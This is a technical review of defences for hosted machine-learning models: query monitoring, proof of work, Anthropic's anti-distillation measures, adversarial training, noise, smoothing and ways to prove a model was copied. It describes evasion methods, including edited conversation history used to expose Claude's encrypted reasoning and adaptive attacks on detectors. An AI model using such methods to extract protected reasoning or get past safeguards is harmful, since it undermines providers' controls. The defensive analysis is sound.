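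5. Flag the picture if it shares more than a set number of these, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker changes ten widely separated values enough to survive the rounding, at most 200 of the 3,053 hashes change, or 6.6%, because each value belongs to at most 20 runs. On average, only about three of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint would be affected, so the two pictures would still match.

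In tests on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every run of the five attacks, usually after two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took more queries, up to about 40 on average, because it starts from a different picture. Blacklight refuses each flagged query but leaves the account open, so an honest customer loses one answer to a false alarm. With those refusals, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

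Li and colleagues report that the 2019 detector caught fewer than 2% of attack queries. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the older design relies on closing the account after one alarm, and one alarm in 51 queries is just under 2%. Blacklight is the better choice where accounts are easy to replace, since an attacker gains little against it by opening a new one.

Both teams also tested attackers who knew about the detector. In Chen and colleagues' first such tests, adapted versions of NES still caused at least 100 detections on average. Blacklight caught 81% to 100% of idealised attacks that need very few queries. However, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that more advanced adaptive attacks can evade detectors that compare individual queries.

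Detectors that look for similar queries can also flag honest customers, who may upload frames from a video or ten photographs of the same product. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), Blacklight flagged every series of highly similar but harmless pictures. Making it less sensitive reduced the false alarms but also let more attacks through. The paper's own detector, which adds a second check, flagged none of the harmless series and caught about as many attacks as Blacklight. The tests used existing attack methods, so they provide little evidence of how the detector would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

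Detectors of this kind cannot recognise a transferred attack that arrives as a single finished picture. They might recognise an attacker who submits dozens of versions of that picture, each built using a different surrogate model, because the versions are near-duplicates.

### What watching queries cannot guarantee

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022), Ari Karchmer studied whether better detectors could permanently solve the problem of model copying. The paper covers any defence that decides from a client's queries whether to keep answering. A perfect defence would let honest clients use the model freely while ensuring that no client could learn the model without being caught.

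Karchmer proved that no efficient defence can meet both requirements for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is very hard. Under that assumption, an attacker can learn such a model through queries that no efficient program can distinguish from honest ones. Deep networks can also represent decision trees, so no defence of this kind can be guaranteed to work for every deep network.

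The theorem doesn't show that a practical attacker can copy a large image classifier unnoticed, and a detector without a guarantee may still catch most real attacks. The theorem also covers only evidence from the queries themselves, not payment details, identity documents, links between accounts, or measures that make every query more expensive.

### Making clients work for their answers

One such measure is proof of work, which requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzle is typically to find a value whose hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. The only known way to find one is to try values one after another, but the provider can check the solution with a single calculation. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work.

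Dziedzic and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, set the difficulty of each client's puzzles according to how much the client's queries reveal. They measured this with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what answers disclose about the data behind them. They report that the puzzles made copying up to 100 times as much work, while ordinary customers' work at most doubled. Unlike defences that alter responses, this one keeps the answers accurate.

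For example, a puzzle with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts, or a tenth of a second on a computer that makes 10 million attempts per second. With 27 zeros it takes about 13 seconds. An attacker who needs 50,000 answers would then spend almost eight days on the puzzles instead of less than an hour and a half. An attacker with 100 such computers would finish in under two hours, so the delay matters most to people with little equipment.

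The calibration has weaknesses similar to PRADA's. An attacker whose images resemble ordinary customers' would get ordinary puzzles, and if the difficulty depends on an account's history, splitting the queries between accounts would make the puzzles easier. But an honest customer who looks suspicious only has to wait longer, which is less harmful than being banned.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

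Anthropic has described the most extensive commercial defence of this kind, built in response to campaigns that used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%.

The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, shows why with an experiment in which a copy trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The copy trained on summaries was evidently still good at programming, but without the copy's score before training, it is hard to say how much it learned from either kind of data.

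In a multi-turn conversation, a developer's program normally resends the earlier messages with each request and can edit them. Attackers had used such edits to expose Claude's reasoning, even though it is encrypted. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that precede the reasoning. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

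A two-stage classifier system looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts the system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguards that block help with biological weapons.

Accounts that keep attempting attacks face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

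**Identity checks and bans.** Anthropic may demand identification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began.

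Anthropic acknowledged that some legitimate developers had to update their software to work with protected context, and that the classifiers block a very small share of harmless requests, for which customers still pay. The company also said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

The claimed fall of 90% to 99% is a wide range, since distillers who used to collect a billion tokens in some period would now get between 10 million and 100 million. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower. The figure seems to describe reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers in large numbers.

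Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so any campaign that has learned to avoid detection would make the fall in data taken from Claude look larger than it is. The company also warned that attackers can move to less protected models from other developers. Distillation overall may therefore not have fallen.

### How many flags are correct

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but whether most flagged requests are hostile depends on how many hostile requests there are. If a service receives *B* honest requests and *H* hostile ones, and its detector has a false-positive rate *f* and catches a share *c* of hostile requests, then

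share of flags that are correct = *cH* / (*cH* + *fB*).

Suppose there are 100 million honest requests, the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the detector catches 90% of hostile requests:

| Hostile requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |

Most of a detector's flags may be correct during a large campaign, but most are false alarms once the campaign ends. If a defence drives away 99% of hostile requests, the share of flags that are correct can fall from 90% to 8%. To get back to 90% with 10,000 hostile requests, the provider would need to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

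False flags also add up over an account's requests. A business that sends 1,000 legitimate requests a day would get one false flag a day on average and, if the errors were independent, would have a 63% chance of at least one each day. Closing accounts after a single flag would soon remove most heavy users. Requiring five flags in a day would reduce the daily chance of wrongly closing this account to about 0.4%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because a customer whose ordinary prompts resemble an attack will set off the classifier repeatedly. Blocking the request is a reasonable response to one flag, but a ban should rest on other evidence as well.

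### Sharing indicators between companies

Some of that evidence can come from other companies. The account networks Anthropic described spread their traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other companies' cloud platforms, so each company may see only part of a campaign. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic shares technical indicators (traces that help identify an attacker) with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

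Indicators help by narrowing the search. Suppose they point to a group of accounts that sent all 10,000 hostile requests in the last row of the table, along with 10,000 honest ones. The same classifier would flag 9,000 hostile requests and about 10 honest ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% across the whole service.

Mistakes spread in the same way, and a customer wrongly linked to a campaign could lose access to several services at once. This could easily happen to a company whose login details an intermediary has stolen. Before banning an account because of another company's report, a provider should check that its own records support the link and give the customer a way to appeal.

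## Training the model to resist altered inputs

A transferred attack can evade query monitoring, so the network itself has to label the altered picture correctly. The best-tested method is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples built against it. This makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, so researchers have also developed defences that reduce accuracy less and address the narrower range of attacks that a hosted service faces.

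### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered every picture as harmfully as the perturbation limit allows:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + *d*, *y*) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings for CIFAR-10 that are typical. One training step goes like this:

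1. Take a batch of 1,024 pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network's current weights, with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.

Training then uses the updated weights to compute a new attack for the next batch. Bartoldson and colleagues also included the loss on unaltered pictures, to balance accuracy on those pictures with accuracy on altered ones.

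Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs because it makes the network rely less on clues that are useful but easy to reverse. Suppose one pixel value is on average 0.005 higher in pictures of ships than in other pictures. Ordinary training gives it a small weight because it helps a little. An attacker who may change it by 0.01 can more than reverse the difference, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero.

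The ten PGD steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation. A single gradient-sign step takes less, but *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that with one-step training, accuracy under attack can fall to nearly zero while accuracy on unaltered pictures stays high. At a limit of 12/255, two of the four one-step methods it compares ended with exactly 0% accuracy under attack. A provider that uses one-step training has to test the model with a stronger attack than the one it trained on.

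### What the best networks achieve

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack with full access to the weights. These are its most robust entries:

| Pictures and limit | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Best ordinary network, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
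| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the most robust network under the L-infinity limit makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest entry in the comparison dates from 2024, so better networks may exist outside the leaderboard.

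*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies networks that have already gone through adversarial training. It replaces any internal value within a set threshold of its channel's average with the average itself. For example, if a channel averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, a value of 2.06 becomes 2.0 and a value of 2.3 stays as it is. This raised accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet.

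The replacement also makes the gradient zero near the average, which can weaken gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients, so the zero gradient probably doesn't explain all of the gain. A cautious provider could still base its plans on the earlier figures.

More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, and it reached 74% accuracy under attack. They predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. In a small study, they found that people disagreed with the original label for about 10% of the attacked pictures. A limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these tiny pictures show, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible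 goal.

### Training against public models only

A provider that keeps its weights secret may not need to withstand a white-box attack. *PubDef* assumes that attackers build adversarial examples on public networks, can't train a surrogate of their own, and can't send many queries because other defences stop them.

The provider chooses one public network from each of four groups: ordinary networks, networks trained against L-infinity changes, networks trained against L2 changes, and networks trained to cope with degraded pictures. It runs PGD on each, then trains its own network to minimise

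*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + Σ πᵢ *L*(θ, *x* + *d*ᵢ, *y*),

where *d*ᵢ is the alteration built on the *i*-th public network and πᵢ is the weight given to it. These alterations don't depend on θ, so the provider can build them once, in advance. With 50 passes through the data, the whole procedure takes about half as long as full adversarial training.

The researchers tested the result with 264 attacks, combining 24 public networks with 11 methods. The figures for attacked pictures are for whichever attack did the most damage:

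| | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Full adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, PubDef was about 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network, and full adversarial training was about 17.4 points less accurate. PubDef also worked well against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10 it had trained on only four of the 264 attacks, and its accuracy was just 1.7 points lower against the worst of the others. Attacking several public networks at once did no better than attacking the best single one.

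The defence fails outside its assumptions. White-box PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and 1,000 queries of Square Attack reduced it to 8.8%. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker might get past the defence by training a private surrogate, for instance on the target's answers, but they did not measure how often this would work.

PubDef's advantage on ImageNet also depends on the size of the network. Swin-L, a much larger network that holds the RobustBench record, has almost the same accuracies as PubDef, 78.8% on unaltered inputs and 62.1% on altered ones, but it achieves the second under white-box attack. A provider that can afford to run such a network gets broader protection for a similar loss of accuracy. One that needs a small, fast network will probably do better with PubDef, if it can keep the weights secret.

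### Ensembles with dissimilar gradients

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. DVERGE and TRS are ensemble training methods designed to make the networks vulnerable to different alterations, for example by making their gradients less similar. The assumption is that an attack that fools one network will then not fool the others.

*PubDef* reports tests of DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training, against the same public-model attacks. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under attack and TRS 66.7%, while a single adversarially trained network kept 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1% and the single network 32.8%, but TRS was about five points less accurate on unaltered pictures. DVERGE could not be trained properly on CIFAR-100 and reached only 6.3% even without an attack.

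Dissimilar gradients also protect an ensemble less than they seem to. Suppose two networks have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other. A small step along one gradient has no effect on the other network's loss, but a step of the same size halfway between them raises both losses by 71% of the maximum, since cos 45° = 0.71. For three such networks the figure is 58%. An attacker can therefore target all the networks together with the same kind of attack and a somewhat larger alteration. None of the 264 attacks was designed for these ensembles, so the results above may overstate how well the ensembles would withstand an adaptive attack.

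### Random noise and certified smoothing

Adding random noise to each input before classifying it makes the answers vary slightly. The defence relies on the attacker having to compare answers to nearly identical queries. If the noise changes the scores more than the attacker's latest alteration does, the attacker can't tell whether that alteration helped.

*PubDef* reports how three CIFAR-10 networks fared against Square Attack, with and without noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02:

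| Network | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Noise alone protected the undefended network about as well as adversarial training did, and it needs no retraining. The same noise removed most of PubDef's accuracy advantage, but with half as much, PubDef was 92.6% accurate without an attack and 75.6% accurate after 1,000 queries. This version of Square Attack did not account for noise. One that did would need more queries but would probably succeed more often, so these figures are not a safe estimate of the worst case. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is another reason for caution, since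 language models working without human help reduced the accuracy of several defences to almost zero.

Randomised smoothing uses noise to obtain a mathematical guarantee. The service classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, then no alteration with an L2 norm below

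*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The service estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the certified L2 radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No adaptive attack can succeed inside that radius. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so this certificate wouldn't cover a typical L-infinity attack.

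Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, tested smoothing on a face classifier, returning the majority label from 100 noisy copies of each picture without checking the certificate. Accuracy was 100% at σ = 0.03, 98.4% at 0.05 and 81.6% at 0.08. Each answer required 100 runs of the network instead of one. At σ = 0.05, smoothing also cut the success rate of a face-reconstruction attack from 73% to 21%. That attack follows changes in the label around a picture, much as HopSkipJump does. Smoothing may therefore also hinder label-only searches for adversarial examples, but they did not test this.

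Smoothing gave little protection against copying. When Jin and colleagues copied a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels, the copy became less accurate as the noise increased, but so did the target.

### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training can also help attackers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained weights for 36 ImageNet architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested transfer using four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions. They altered 2,000 pictures with a momentum-based attack, at an L-infinity limit of 16/255.

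The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

| | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 64% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching to a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of robust targets by another 35 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only six. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks all rely on the visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so damaging those parts affects all of them. Ordinary surrogates worked better in some pairs where the surrogate and target were closely related. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, while the robust version reduced it only to 22.9%.

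The size of the effect is uncertain because the test allowed large changes to the pictures. Awad and colleagues had trained the robust networks to resist changes of only 2/255, but the attacker could use up to 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that untargeted attacks at 16/255 overstate transfer because changes that large can damage a picture enough to confuse any network. They recommend a limit of 4/255 for untargeted attacks.

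Other work supports the effect on robust targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also found that defended surrogates were better on average against defended targets. But it found undefended surrogates better against undefended targets, contrary to Awad and colleagues. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that attacks transfer weakly between robust and ordinary versions of the same ResNet-50. They also found shared weaknesses in purification, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it. With perturbations limited to 4/255, attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average.

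A company that publishes robust weights may make other companies' robust services easier to attack, as well as its own. One more robust network probably adds little to the general risk, because RobustBench already offers dozens. Publishing weights also helps defenders, who need public robust networks for methods such as PubDef. Before releasing weights, a company should use them to attack its own hosted models, especially any that share their pretraining or data.

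### Whether robust models are easier to copy

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, used Knockoff Nets to copy ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. For house numbers, they queried one ordinary target and eight robust ones with ImageNet pictures. The copies' accuracy was:

| Queries | Ordinary target | Average of eight robust targets | Best of the eight |
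|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |

Fidelity followed the same pattern. Robust targets were somewhat easier to copy, mainly at small query budgets. Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity, but that figure comes from the most favourable cases. Two robust targets have the same results as each other at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a transcription error.

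Khaled and colleagues trained their robust target models with adversarial examples that they built once and added to the training data. Full adversarial training, the min-max method, instead attacks the changing network at every step and normally lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Their robust house-number classifiers were slightly more accurate on such pictures than the undefended one, so the result may not apply to networks trained by the min-max method.

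They also report that the copies resisted adversarial examples about as well as the robust targets did. But they seem to have built those examples against the targets, so the test shows only that the attacks transferred poorly, not that a copy would withstand an attack built on the copy itself. A provider can test that by copying its own model and running PGD on the copy.

### Choosing between the defences

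Attackers can get the weights if the model runs on customers' devices or the company publishes them. In that case, only full adversarial training or smoothing built into the model offers useful protection, because attackers can leave out noise that the service adds separately.

PubDef is the better choice for a small network if the weights are secret, transfer attacks are the main risk, and attackers are unlikely to build a close surrogate. If attackers can build one, because suitable data is public or the service is easy to copy, the provider should use full adversarial training and accept the loss of accuracy.

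If the main risk is repeated queries, account limits and detection of near-duplicates should come first, because they reduce accuracy less for honest customers. Noise is a reasonable addition, preferably on top of PubDef or adversarial training. Smoothing is worth the extra computation only when the provider needs a guarantee against small L2 changes.

If the main risk is copying, the provider should limit the information in its answers and watch for extraction instead of using any of these defences. If it needs adversarial training for another reason, it should repeat the copying test afterwards, at small query budgets as well as large ones.

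## Showing that a suspect model is a copy

A provider that can't prevent copying may want to show that a competitor's model is a copy, usually with no more access to that model than any customer has. Agreement between the two models on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of copying. In the experiment with the Instagram classifier, a network trained without any of the target's answers agreed with the target almost as often as a copy did. The provider therefore needs some behaviour that a copy would inherit and an independently trained model would lack.

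### Watermarks, fingerprints and traces of training data

A watermark is unusual behaviour that the owner plants in the target. In the simplest version, the owner takes a trigger set of pictures unrelated to the model's task, gives each a random label, and trains the target on them. Anyone who steals the weights also gets the watermark, but someone who trains a copy on the target's answers may never send a query that resembles a trigger, so the copy may not learn the watermark.

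Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reviewed 16 ways of proving ownership, including two watermarks designed to survive extraction. Entangled watermarks add a small pattern to ordinary pictures of one class and label them as another. Training also pushes the network to represent the marked pictures much like genuine pictures of the second class, so a copy that learns to recognise that class tends to learn the watermark too. DAWN leaves the network unchanged but uses a secret key to pick a small share of each client's queries, returns wrong labels for them, and keeps those queries as triggers. A copy trained on those answers learns the mistakes, but honest customers also get a few wrong answers.

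A fingerprint is a set of inputs that reveals behaviour the target already has, so the owner can make one after release without changing the model. To make a fingerprint from conferrable adversarial examples, the owner trains several copies of the target and several independent models. The owner then searches for altered inputs that the copies, but not the independent models, misclassify in the same way as the target.

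Dataset inference tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A network's training examples tend to lie further from its decision boundaries than unseen examples do, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The tester measures the suspect model's distances for the owner's training pictures and for public ones, then checks whether the two groups differ significantly. A model that a competitor trained independently on the same data can also test positive.

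### A test with 100 fingerprints

Suppose the owner of a ten-class classifier has 100 fingerprint inputs, and the suspect gives the same wrong label as the target on 30 of them. If an independent model matches each input with probability *p*, the chance of at least 30 matches is

Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 30 to 100,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs out of 100. With ten classes, 10% seems a natural value for *p*, but adversarial examples often transfer, and separately trained networks may make the same mistake. The conclusion depends heavily on how often they do:

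| Match rate of independent models | Chance of 30 or more matches | Matches needed to bring the chance below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 41 million | 21 |
| 25% | 15% | 40 |

At a match rate of 25%, a provider that tested 200 innocent models would expect about 30 of them to reach 30 matches.

The formula also assumes that each input is an independent trial. If the 100 fingerprints were ten groups of ten near-identical pictures, and each group always matched or failed together, 30 matches would mean only three matching groups out of ten. An independent model with a 10% chance of matching each group would match at least three of them 7% of the time. The owner should therefore build fingerprints from varied pictures and measure *p* on independent models instead of assuming it.

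Liu and colleagues measured match rates for CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 triggers per method. Their copies started from the target's own weights and went through further training on its answers:

| Method | Highest rate, independent models | Lowest rate, copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures with random labels | 10% | 48% |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8% | 64% |
| DAWN | 1% | 76% |
| Conferrable adversarial examples | 28% | 87% |

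Four of the methods separated copies from independent models, although the fingerprints' 28% shows that a match rate of 25% is realistic. Dataset inference failed to separate them because, on its own scale, an independent model scored as high as 90% and a copy as low as 73%, so no threshold could have worked for every model. These scores probably overlapped because the independent models' training data resembled the owner's.

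### How well the evidence survives

These results show that all four signals can survive fine-tuning, but a copy trained from scratch is a harder case. In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two watermarks and two fingerprints on CIFAR-10 copies made by extraction. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing gives 50%. The older methods scored between 41% and 80%, and entangled watermarks reached at most 63%.

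The older methods may be better than this suggests, because Shen and colleagues had to rebuild them without the original code. They report that their version of IPGuard, a fingerprint that should leave the target model unchanged, cut a ResNet's accuracy from 95.7% to 91.1%, so it evidently differed from the original design.

Watermarks stored directly in the weights are fragile, and Liu and colleagues say they are easy to remove. Checking for them also requires access to the suspect model's weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint spread across the way a language model structures its answers on chosen subjects. It reports that the fingerprint remained detectable after pruning (deleting some of the weights), reduced numerical precision, fine-tuning and distillation.

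### What CREDIT certifies

CREDIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes shortly before its final answer. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the target's embeddings. To test a suspect, the owner runs *n* inputs through both models and estimates the mutual information, which measures how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's and is zero when they are unrelated.

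The noise puts a ceiling on this score for any suspect, β = *n*Δ²/2σ², where Δ is the largest difference that changing one input can make to the target's embedding. CREDIT declares the suspect a copy if its score exceeds

τ = β[1 − ρ · exp(−*Q*β/(η*dn*))].

Here *Q* is the attacker's query budget, *d* is the length of the embedding, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. If *I* is the average score that a copy would get, the guarantee is

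chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2*n*τ²/*C*²)

chance of missing a copy ≤ exp(−2*n*(*I* − τ)²/*C*²),

with *C* = 2(2*k* + 1) ln *n*, where *k* is a setting of the estimator.

The proof assumes that copies score above τ on average and that independent models score close to zero, but whether this holds for a particular suspect is much of what a court would need to know. Shen and colleagues also define an independent model as one trained from scratch on unrelated data, but a real competitor may well have used similar data or the same public pretrained weights. The owner has to guess the query budget and needs the suspect's embeddings, which a prediction service normally doesn't return.

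CREDIT reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 with four architectures. It lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. In one test, copies scored 2.29, while independent models scored about 0.05 in a separate check. Attempts to disguise copies reduced their accuracy by up to 10% but lowered the score only to 2.20.

The certificate guarantees far less than these measurements suggest. With the suggested 1,000 inputs, *k* = 3 and a threshold halfway between zero and 2.29, the formulas guarantee only that the chance of each kind of error is at most 76%. Bringing both below 1% would take about 38,000 inputs if the scores stayed the same, but CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000. The perfect AUC doesn't confirm the formula for τ either, because it shows only that some threshold would have separated the models. CREDIT looks promising as a measurement, but its guarantee is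 too weak for an owner to present the result as mathematically certain.

### Evidence made by a dishonest accuser

Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can also cheat by submitting transferable adversarial examples as its trigger set, which makes models unrelated to its own appear to be copies. They made the accuser's task harder by requiring it to register its evidence in a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed digital record, before the suspect model existed.

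When the judge set the threshold midway between independent models and copies, the false claims still succeeded against all six methods tested, including DAWN, entangled watermarks and dataset inference. At the threshold least favourable to the accuser, the claims failed against only one method. Independent CIFAR-10 classifiers matched 69% to 100% of the false triggers. Amazon's Rekognition service matched 68%, although the researchers knew nothing about its network or training data. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to train the models used to build them.

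The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare private data is harder to claim falsely. Liu and colleagues propose several safeguards for other cases:

- The judge trains independent models and runs the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also appear to be copies, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who can query the judge's models repeatedly could learn to get around this, so the judge should limit the number of claims.
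- The judge creates the triggers. This works for fingerprints and most watermarks, but not for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, because the accuser could have manipulated the training data beforehand.
- With DAWN, customers sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them later. An accuser could still collude with a customer.

Adversarial training also gives the accused company some protection. It cut the match rate on one false trigger set from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced match rate would still exceed the midway threshold of 29% for the simplest watermark. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found existing fingerprints vulnerable to false claims, and proposed fingerprints that must reproduce a signature chosen in advance.

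Having the judge test independent models is probably the most useful of these measures, since it also provides the match rate that an honest accuser needs. But the accuser has to disclose evidence for the judge to check it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, points out that triggers are harder to evade when they are secret, but that a neutral party needs to reproduce the result without revealing triggers the owner wants to reuse.

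### Watermarked text that marks its students

A language model's owner can watermark the text it generates. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method called Gumbel-max. For every possible next token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking number *R* between 0 and 1. The method picks the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token.

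Suppose "big" has probability 0.6 and "large" 0.4, and the key gives them *R* values of 0.5 and 0.8. The model writes the word with the higher value of *R*^(1/probability), which is "large", because 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57 and 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32. The key would give different numbers after other words, and averaged over all of them, each token keeps its original probability. Someone with the key can recalculate *R* for every token in a text and average −ln(1 − *R*), which is 1.61 for "large". Ordinary text averages about 1, while marked text averages more because the model tends to choose tokens with high *R*.

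Some watermarks are "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on marked text picks up faint traces of the pattern. Sander and colleagues found such traces in copies trained on reasoning marked with Gumbel-max, TextSeal or Google's SynthID. *BitMark* (2025) found the same effect in image generators, where the test identified a fine-tuned model of the same design 99.7% of the time, at a 1% false positive rate.

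A language model that isn't a copy can also show apparent traces of a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a test for watermarks that favour a secret "green" list of tokens. The tester feeds marked text to the suspect model and counts how many of its predicted next tokens are green. If half of all tokens are green, about half the predictions should be green by chance, but a model whose language resembles that of the model that generated the marked text can exceed that share without having been trained on any marked text.

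Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, deal with chance resemblance by comparing the real key with 999 decoy keys. The test works from the suspect's text alone:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to a set of prompts, and the target's answers to other prompts under each of the 1,000 keys.
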